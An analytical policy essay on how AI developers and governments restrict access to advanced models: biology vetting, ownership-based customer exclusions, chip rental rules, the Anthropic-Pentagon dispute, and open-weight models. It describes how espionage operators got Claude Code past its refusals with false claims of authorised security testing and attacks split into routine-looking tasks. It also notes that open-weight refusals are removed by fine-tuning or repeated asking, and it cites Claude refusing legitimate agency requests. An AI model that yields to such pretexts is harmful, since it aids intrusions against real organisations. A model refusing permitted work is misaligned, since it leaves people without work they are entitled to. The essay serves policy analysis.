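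Many of these tools come from university laboratories, which may lack the money and staff to run a service and check its users. Publishing a model for anyone to download is cheaper. NTI therefore wants research funders to offer free or cheap computing to developers who follow managed-access procedures, and to pay for new platforms where needed. Without this support, a small laboratory would have to pay for a restriction that mostly benefits other people. Some developers instead leave data on dangerous viruses out of a model's training.

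NTI's *Responsible Development & Dissemination of AIxBio Models* warns that managed access must balance biosecurity with equitable access, which NTI considers feasible but difficult.

### Who can get the credentials?

A rule can treat all applicants alike and still favour those from rich countries. A large American university has a biosafety office, a legal department and staff who can document its security. A good laboratory in a poorer country may have none of these, and its government may not issue the certificate a developer asks for. Wybitul suggests that developers work with regional authorities and review such applicants individually until a better system exists. That would help, but reviewers would need to know enough about each country's institutions to recognise a sound application.

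Certificates can also measure the wrong thing. Biosafety training teaches people to handle pathogens safely in a laboratory. A computational biologist who studies how antibodies bind to viruses may never handle a virus and so have no reason to hold a certificate, even though the question about surface proteins is central to their work.

Location sometimes excluded people before anyone looked at their qualifications. OpenAI first offered GPT-Rosalind only to qualified business customers in the United States, and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide nearly five months later, in September 2026. Until then, even a leading European institute could not get access by proving it was careful.

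OpenAI's terms for biology research require customers to compensate the company for certain claims by third parties if someone uses the customer's access in breach of the terms. This gives institutions a good reason to supervise their researchers, but small institutions may be unable to accept the financial risk.

Excluding scientists also makes suspicious behaviour harder to interpret. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which researchers had used Claude for potentially dangerous biology. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, describes one from May, in which a user affiliated with a military research institute wanted help with a grant application to alter the chikungunya virus. That headline overstates the evidence. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*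 reports that Anthropic could not determine whether the researchers' intentions were benign, and closed the accounts because the researchers had combined sensitive work with efforts to conceal it.

Scientists in a country Anthropic doesn't serve would have to hide their location to use the model, even for honest work, so hiding it is weak evidence of a plan to build a weapon. Hiding the purpose of the work is more worrying, though a scientist whose legitimate questions keep being refused has some reason to reword them. A vetting programme open to such scientists would make concealment better evidence of bad intent, because honest users would have another way to get an answer.

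### The trusted insider

Someone can meet every requirement and still do harm. A few weeks after the September 11 attacks in 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. The letters infected 22 people and killed five. About 32,000 people took preventive antibiotics, and decontaminating postal buildings cost over $200 million, according to Hindustan Times.

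The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's infectious-disease institute in Maryland, had sent the anthrax letters and had acted alone. He had spent years working on anthrax vaccines and had helped investigators with the case. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

Part of that evidence was genetic. Investigators believed the spores in the letters descended from a flask in Ivins's laboratory. In 2011 a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, found the genetic evidence consistent with this but not conclusive, and said that science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The committee did not judge whether Ivins was guilty, and the FBI also relied on other evidence, such as his working hours and emails.

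If the FBI was right, the attacker was among the people most likely to pass a biosafety check, because he had a real identity, a respected employer and a good reason to ask about anthrax. He also already had the bacteria, so screening DNA orders could not have stopped him. If the FBI had the wrong man, we can learn less about insiders from the case, but credentials would still be poor evidence of intent.

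Vetting may still reduce the overall danger by excluding the much larger number of people without credentials. But the people it admits are unusually capable of using what they learn. An approved virologist probably has a laboratory, which a novice may not, and the skill to notice when the model is wrong.

OpenAI tries to make the customer's institution responsible for part of this problem. Its form for biology research asks organisations to confirm that they have ways to report misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and a named person responsible for insider threats. They must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse. Most of this depends on the institution's word, and colleagues may be slow to suspect someone they have trusted for years. Records of who asked what would help investigators afterwards and might deter someone who expects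 to be caught.

The other protection is to keep checking requests after approving the person. DNA suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, however well they know the customer, and OpenAI's special-access programme still blocks help with weapons. These checks could stop an approved scientist who openly asks for something forbidden, but they are much less likely to stop one who asks only questions his job would normally involve.

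## Excluding customers by country and ownership

Anthropic and OpenAI exclude some customers regardless of their credentials or plans. Each company keeps a list of supported countries, and people elsewhere may not use its products. Anthropic also turns away companies in supported countries if their owners are in unsupported ones. In November 2026 the US government applied a similar test to companies that rent advanced chips. These rules mainly target foreign governments, which might use a model for spying or war, and rival developers, which might copy it.

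### Country lists and the ownership test

By 2025 Anthropic did not offer its commercial services in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). OpenAI had blocked its services in China in 2024. But a company in an unsupported country can open a subsidiary that has a real address in a supported one.

Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, published on 4 September 2025, bars any organisation that is controlled from an unsupported region through its ownership, wherever it operates. This includes any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in such regions.

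The test is simple when one company directly owns a majority of another. If a Beijing company owns 60 per cent of a software firm in Paris, the firm may not use Claude. The test is harder to apply if the Beijing company owns 60 per cent of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60 per cent of the Paris firm. Multiplying the two stakes gives the Beijing company only 36 per cent of the Paris firm, but it controls the firm through the holding company. Anthropic does not explain how it counts indirect stakes, although its broader wording about control would probably cover this case. That wording could also cover a company whose 40 per cent Chinese shareholder appoints most of the board, but such a company cannot tell from the announcement whether it may use Claude.

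The ownership test is based on who owns the employer, whereas the June 2026 order was based on each person's nationality. Under the ownership test, a French engineer at the Paris firm loses access, while a Chinese engineer at a French-owned firm keeps it.

Anthropic's main reason was that authoritarian governments can legally compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their employees prefer. It also feared that subsidiaries would build applications for foreign militaries, or use Claude to speed up their own AI development and compete with American companies. The last reason is partly commercial, but the ban also cost Anthropic money. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the possible effect on revenue in the hundreds of millions, so short-term profit is unlikely to have been the motive.

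Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called Anthropic's move the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China, but OpenAI had already done so. A commentator quoted by the Daily Tribune (2025) said, more accurately, that no major US AI company had formally and publicly imposed such a prohibition before.

OpenAI added an identity check in April 2025. Organisations might have to provide government-issued identification from a supported country to use some of its future models through its API, according to Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models*. OpenAI said it added the check because a small minority of developers deliberately broke its usage policies. Techzine thought OpenAI also wanted to prevent copying, since it had investigated whether a group linked to the Chinese developer DeepSeek took large amounts of data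 in late 2024.

Document checks and ownership tests exclude different customers. A Chinese researcher in Berlin whose only identification is a Chinese passport would fail the document check, while a Chinese-owned company might pass it if an employee had a German identity card. OpenAI also let each document verify only one organisation every 90 days. Registering 1,000 organisations in that time would require 1,000 documents, so the limit hinders mass registration much more than it hinders one determined spy.

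### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Within about two weeks of announcing the ownership rule, Anthropic detected a group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful.

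Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding a flaw and preparing to exploit it, and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. The operators mostly relied on existing open-source security tools, which the model ran.

Anthropic's country rule already prohibited use from China, but it did not keep the group out. Anthropic does not explain how the group obtained its accounts. The group may have disguised its location, used false identities or bought access from a reseller, and each would need a different remedy.

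The operators next had to get past Claude's training to refuse harmful requests. They claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and to be testing defences, and they divided the attack into tasks that each looked routine. The false story worked for long enough to launch the campaign. Campbell and colleagues measured the opposite error, in which true statements of authorisation led to more refusals. Later vetted-access programmes require evidence, which would at least have made the lie harder to sustain.

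Monitoring eventually detected the group because its activity was so sustained. Over the next ten days, Anthropic closed accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Monitoring stopped the campaign, but only after some break-ins had succeeded. Anthropic does not say when the campaign began, so the length of the delay is unknown.

The model's errors also slowed the attackers. Some passwords it listed as stolen did not work, and some findings it presented as important discoveries were public information, so the operators had to check its results. Defenders cannot count on these errors, since a more reliable model would make fewer of them.

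Security researchers outside Anthropic criticised the report for lacking technical evidence, and some doubted that the model had worked so independently. Anthropic named no victims and published no network addresses or file signatures that other defenders could use to look for the same group. It inferred the model's share of the work from the speed and volume of requests, but published neither the underlying data nor its grounds for attributing the campaign to the Chinese state. If the attribution is wrong, we can learn little from the case about excluding China, although the model's refusals would still have failed.

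### Accounts used to copy Claude

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. Training on a model's answers, called distillation, is a normal way for a developer to make a smaller version of its own model, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic objected that these companies had used it to copy a competitor's model, in breach of Anthropic's terms of service and regional restrictions. Eastland's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model* describes a letter Anthropic sent to senators and White House officials in June, which made a similar accusation against Alibaba involving almost 25,000 accounts.

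| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, ways to avoid censored topics |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Software engineering and reasoning by agents |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies accused in February, accounted for less than 1 per cent of their combined total, while MiniMax accounted for about 79 per cent.

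A provider that examined accounts one at a time might see nothing unusual in a campaign like the one Alibaba is alleged to have run. In *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*, Kanchwala dates the alleged campaign from 22 April to 5 June, or 45 days. The 28.8 million exchanges over 25,000 accounts average about 26 per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily exceed.

Anthropic instead looked for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of variations on the same prompt. It says it traced some requests to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

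According to Anthropic, the accused companies reached Claude through commercial resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, replaced them as Anthropic closed them, and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. A country exclusion is hard to enforce against such resellers because their accounts appear to belong to customers in permitted places.

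DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported the February accusations, and Alibaba told Bloomberg it had no comment. The claims rest on records only Anthropic holds, though it says industry partners corroborated some of them. Fortune questioned where copying ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic argues that Chinese developers' progress depends on such copying "in significant part", but it gives no measurement of how much the copied answers improved the other companies' models.

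Anthropic responded by improving its detection, sharing information with other companies and tightening checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups. Fraudsters had exploited these routes most often. The stricter checks also affect honest students, researchers and small companies, some of whom chose these routes because they could not afford the ordinary ones.

### The rule on rented computing power

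A Chinese developer that cannot use Claude can train its own model, but this takes a lot of computing power. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies found they could rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of these chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

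A rule from October 2023 restricted exports of chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it did not expressly cover renting them. In May 2026 the Commerce Department said in guidance that it would enforce licence requirements for Chinese companies' offices abroad. An industry source quoted in The Standard's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips had been exported in the previous year, while the department had left the matter open.

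The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 deals with renting directly. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives more than a set amount of computing power to companies that are based in listed countries or whose ultimate parent is based there. The list comprises Macau and 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

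The set amount is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

*BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports TechCrunch's calculation that about 750 chips reach the limit. A data centre with faster chips reaches it with fewer.

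The total applies to a single data centre or to several that share their work through a digital link, so an operator could not avoid the rule by splitting customers between such centres. Suppose a Malaysian operator rents 400 H100s to a Beijing AI developer and 400 to a Shanghai carmaker. Neither customer exceeds the limit alone, but WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a count that seems to combine them, which would give about 12.7 million.

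Chips that are already installed can also need a licence, because the government treats a change to a restricted use as a new transfer. A chip's owner may therefore need authorisation to serve a new customer, even if the chip has not moved. Data centres that already serve listed companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue doing so.

Suppliers must check who owns or controls a data centre's customers. If the data centre will not provide enough information, the government presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The checks extend to customers that train or provide models for listed companies, which makes it harder to rent through an intermediary like the resellers Anthropic described.

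Under one exception based on use, a data centre needs no licence under this rule to provide computing power solely for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content, as long as the exporter reports the arrangement. An online shop in China can therefore rent chips to choose which shoes to show a customer, but above the limit, the data centre needs a licence if the shop wants to use the chips to generate an advertisement.

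### Who wrote the rule, and can anyone challenge it?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export bureau, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, remarked, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (quoted in Stan, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026).

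The rule's legal basis is uncertain, partly because it is unclear whether remote use counts as an export, a doubt the June order also raised. WilmerHale points out that the bureau had supported the bill to extend its powers to remote access, and that bill has not become law. The bureau now claims that its 2023 rule already prohibited some of this renting. If so, companies that thought the business was lawful may have been breaking the rules for three years. The bureau encourages violators to report themselves.

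Companies can still contest this rule more easily than Anthropic could contest the June order. They can read the threshold, apply for a licence and submit comments until 19 January 2027, although the rule took effect before anyone could comment. Foreign governments have fewer formal ways to influence it. China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*.

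### Repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule

The same document formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had published in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce. Under that rule, the United States and 18 close allies would have faced few restrictions, a middle group of countries would have faced limits, and all other countries could not have bought the chips at all. Buyers in the middle group could have imported up to 1,700 H100s without a licence, Tom's Hardware reports, or about 27 million TPP. That is more than twice the new threshold, although the old allowance covered chips a buyer imported and the new threshold covers computing power that listed companies use.

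The Diffusion Rule had also put certain AI model weights on the list of controlled technologies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the repeal removed this category. The government tightened control of the hardware while dropping a published control on the models. The June order relied on other powers, so the repeal does not prevent another letter like it.

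### Headquarters as evidence of state influence

A company's headquarters and ownership are better evidence of state influence than an employee's citizenship. A government can pressure a parent company to give orders to its subsidiary, and the subsidiary's staff may have to comply even if they are honest. Ownership is also easier to check than intentions because it can be looked up in company registers, at least when owners do not hide it.

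The ownership test works better against copying than against espionage. Anthropic wants to stop foreign developers from copying Claude, and a developer usually has a known headquarters. A state espionage group does not register under its own name, so asking about its parent company would not have stopped the 2025 campaign. The test works best against companies that answer truthfully, which are probably the least likely to be planning an attack.

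Exclusion is easier to enforce for chips than for accounts. A reseller can create a new account in minutes, while 750 advanced chips are expensive and need a building, power and a supplier. There are also far fewer large data centres than Claude accounts. Enforcement still appears imperfect. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

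The restrictions also affect many companies with no connection to espionage. A German maker of hospital software could lose access to Claude because a Chinese appliance company bought 51 per cent of its shares. Anthropic's announcement includes no exemption for low-risk work and no way to appeal. A record of good conduct would not help the German company much either, because Anthropic is concerned about what a government might force the company to do later. The company could switch to a downloadable Chinese model, but that would do little to reduce its dependence on China.

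The chip rule is more lenient towards small users than Anthropic's ownership test. Its list includes Haiti and the Central African Republic, which are under arms embargoes but unlikely to build advanced AI models for their armies. A Haitian start-up that rents 20 chips stays far below the threshold unless the data centre's other customers from listed countries push the total above it. Anthropic's test has no minimum company size, so a three-person company with a Chinese parent loses access just as a large developer does.

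Another part of the chip rule is less careful, requiring licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because the government thinks buyers there are more likely to pass them on. A Brazilian company that serves only Brazilian hospitals needs a licence, while a nearby American-owned data centre can receive the same chips without one if the supplier reports them each month. The Brazilian company can at least apply for a licence by showing who its customers are, whereas Anthropic's published rule gives a Chinese-owned hospital supplier no such option.

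## Limits on use by a military customer

Anthropic adopted its ownership rule partly to keep Claude away from foreign militaries. It sold Claude to the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, but barred the department from using the model for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare (roughly, weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement). In early 2026 the department demanded that Anthropic drop both limits. When Anthropic refused, the department declared the company a risk to its supply chain. The dispute was entirely about what an approved customer may do with a model, since nobody doubted who the customer was or that it could lawfully do military work.

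### What the contract allowed

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest public record of the dispute and sets out the facts that neither side contested. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers, through other companies' platforms. The department's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret work, and in July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

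The department already had looser terms than the public. It could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, which Fable 5's filters would later block for ordinary users. Only the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare became a serious obstacle.

### A contractual limit and a technical block

Claude Gov has a much weaker version of the real-time safeguards on Anthropic's public models. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The two bans were in the usage policy, which the customer had promised to follow, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

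Anthropic also cannot read the department's prompts, and it cannot alter or switch off a model once it is running on the department's systems. If an official used Claude Gov for mass surveillance, the people best placed to notice would be inside the department, or perhaps at the contractors that run the platforms, and Anthropic would have to hear about it from one of them.

Anthropic could ask how the military was using Claude, but asking carried a risk. An Anthropic executive questioned a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, later cited this as a reason to distrust the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already told the department that the company had no objection to that use. A supplier that cannot see how a customer uses its model, and cannot safely ask, is unlikely to discover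 a breach of its limits.

A technical block does not depend on anyone detecting a breach, but it can stop legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency, used an ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic and its partners then arranged suitable access. A similar refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths. A contract clause cannot interrupt an operation, although a model might still refuse because of its training.

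### From negotiation to designation

In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin pointed out that these threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential.

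Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. It was based on a four-page memo by Michael, although the department's regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

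The designation put much more than the original contract at risk. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures together could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

### Two courts, two results

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
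| Whose conduct can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the department acted, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Procedures the department skipped | A serious error | A harmless error |
| Result | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September |

In California, Lin held that the first law concerns covert sabotage, not open disagreement about contract terms. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. The government dropped that claim in court and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. But the department tests each new model before using it, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than similar AI models. Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against protected speech. The government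 also admitted that no law allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic.

The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court gave more weight to the department's control of vital technology during a war than to one company's financial losses. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that in September the majority read the second law as covering suppliers with no hostile intent. The majority thought Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery.

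*D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, identifies two pieces of evidence behind this conclusion: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a potential operation would violate its terms. If these are the two incidents in Lin's order, she describes them much more mildly, writing that the refusals came from a commercial model and that the executive who raised questions took no further action.

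The majority was right that a model can fail when a soldier needs it, but that is a reason to test every supplier's model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, a description that applies equally to Anthropic's competitors. The majority could reply that a company opposed to certain uses is more likely to train its model to refuse them. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

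On 13 October Anthropic petitioned the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

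The court had not decided by then, so the California injunction still blocked one designation while the other remained in force. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advised defence contractors to keep complying with the designation still in force. The California injunction did not oblige the department to buy Claude, and Lin accepted that the department may choose any AI supplier.

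### The department's argument

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. Voters can remove the officials in charge but not a supplier's executives, an objection that also applies to suppliers choosing their customers. If every supplier listed its own forbidden uses, commanders would have to check their plans against private contracts as well as the law.

The department also says it wants neither of the uses Anthropic would forbid. According to the local news site WFMD, department spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the department did not want AI to develop weapons that operate without human involvement. On this view, the bans protect nobody and only let a private company judge whether the military has obeyed the rules.

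A further, practical objection is that a commander under missile attack cannot wait for a supplier to answer the phone. Michael says that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the Trump-aligned think tank America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But Thayer thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical technology keeps control over lawful military uses.

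Michael later described Anthropic's limits much more broadly, saying in a CNBC interview on 20 November that the company's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, which would exclude much of the defence industry (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). That doesn't match the court record, in which Anthropic had agreed to drop most restrictions and the parties were arguing about two. The department's argument about who should decide applies regardless of the number of bans, but its claim that the terms made Claude unusable for ordinary military work is much weaker if there were only two.

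### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic made a different case for each ban. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations. Tests could confirm or refute this claim about Claude's reliability. The argument would no longer hold if later models became reliable enough, so it supports a temporary ban better than a permanent one.

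The surveillance ban depends more on a judgement about law. Amodei argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. An agency might lawfully hold travel, payment and telephone records on millions of people but have only enough analysts to study a few hundred of them, which protects everyone else. A model could profile every person in the files. A contract for "all lawful uses" would allow this until Congress or a court forbade it.

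This answers Parnell's point that mass surveillance is already illegal, because Anthropic's ban matters most where the surveillance is still lawful. But the department's objection is also strongest there, since Anthropic would be deciding a question that lawmakers have not settled. Anthropic replied that it was only declining to supply a tool. Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular military operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

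Whether a supplier's refusal amounts to a veto depends on the alternatives. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors. If that was true, Anthropic could not have stopped the department from doing anything. If only three companies made models good enough for a task, and all three refused, they would come much closer to a veto. The designation creates the opposite danger, because a supplier that can lose billions for declining two uses has little practical freedom to decline.

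### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth's January memo required "any lawful use" language in all the department's AI contracts, so other suppliers presumably had to accept it for new work. He told Anthropic that the other suppliers had never raised its concerns.

OpenAI announced its own deal hours after the department said it would cut ties with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer". In an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei called this "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the department of lying about the issues. He ran the competitor that had just lost the business, so his description isn't neutral. Lin's order does not reproduce OpenAI's contract or any other supplier's, and it does not settle whether their terms differ in substance from what Anthropic wanted.

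A clause that forbids surveillance only where the law already forbids it adds very little to "all lawful uses". Anthropic wanted a ban that applied even where the law allowed surveillance.

If a safety layer can refuse requests, it could matter more than either clause, because it would work without anyone outside the department having to detect a breach. OpenAI might then have kept tighter control than Anthropic while signing looser terms. But such a layer could also refuse a request during an operation, which the department said it feared from Claude. If the department accepted that risk from OpenAI, concern about reliability explains less of its dispute with Anthropic.

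Some OpenAI and Google employees disagreed with the department. Clearinghouse lists court briefs they signed in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic. Former civilian heads of the armed services also supported the company.

### Should the state be exempt?

Vetted biologists and penetration testers still face limits, such as OpenAI's block on help with weapons. An army is far larger than a testing firm, and its leaders may not know what every office does with a model.

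Limits on weapons and cyber uses suit private customers such as virologists, who have no lawful reason to build a weapon. A military may lawfully use force, so it is reasonable to remove some of those limits for it. But the state also has powers over its own citizens that no private customer has, such as collecting their records by legal compulsion. Those powers are a reason to keep a limit on domestic surveillance even when removing most of the others.

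The supplier is badly placed to police such a limit because it cannot see classified use and lacks a public mandate. An inspector with security clearance could read the prompts and risk scores that Claude Gov already records, and report breaches to Congress or a court. This would address much of the department's objection to private oversight, provided the inspector did not answer to the officials they were checking.

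Congress could also write the two bans into law, or reject them after a public debate. Legislation is slow, and secrecy would still make breaches hard to find. But a law would apply to any model the military used, while Anthropic's clauses apply only to Claude. In his November interview, Michael said the department was no longer using Claude for war activities.

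## Models whose weights anyone can download

Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, but it knew who its customer was. The developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, usually doesn't know who its users are. They run the model on their own computers without applying for access or opening an account, so the developer cannot vet them or revoke their access. It also never sees their prompts, so it cannot block answers or keep a log.

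Trained refusal comes with the weights, but users can train it away. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, cite earlier work in which at most several hundred steps of fine-tuning undid even safeguards designed to resist tampering. Attackers may not need to fine-tune the model at all. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), mentions that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and that the testers asked again until it complied.

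Some developers also host their open-weight models and filter the hosted version. Baptista and Chen report that the Chinese company Z.ai added systems to screen requests to its GLM-5.3 model and monitor the model's work. But anyone who runs the weights privately can leave those systems out. A developer also cannot correct a mistake after publishing the weights, because it cannot recall the copies.

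### How far open models trail closed ones

Losing both controls matters more because open-weight models appear to be only months behind closed ones. AISI estimated that DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, had cyber capabilities similar to those of leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

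To measure the lag, AISI finds a closed model that scores about the same as the open one and counts the months between their release dates. It used 70 short tasks, some suitable for a data analyst and others for someone with over ten years in cybersecurity, and gave each model five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

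AISI also ran each model ten times on its simulated 32-step attack on a company network. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models for hacking even when new. The estimate of 4 to 7 months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's US counterpart, CAISI (2026), estimated that the DeepSeek model was about eight months behind in overall capability.

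AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities, so its estimate does not cover biology, for example. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not try to get the best possible performance from them.

Two newer Chinese models narrowed the gap further on some tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers Moonshot AI's July model. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* collects later results for GLM-5.3, released in August.

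| Open model | Test | Its result | Closed models' result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Average steps completed in the 32-step attack | 17 | 28.5 |
| Kimi K3 | Exploits that let an attacker run any code, from 41 browser flaws | 0 | 20 on average |
| GLM-5.3 | Irregular's attack scenarios, completed at least once | 3 of 13 | 9 of 10 for GPT-6 Astra, in a different set of tests |
| GLM-5.3 | Attempts that produced a working exploit, in Anthropic's tests | 12 per cent | 14 per cent for Mythos |

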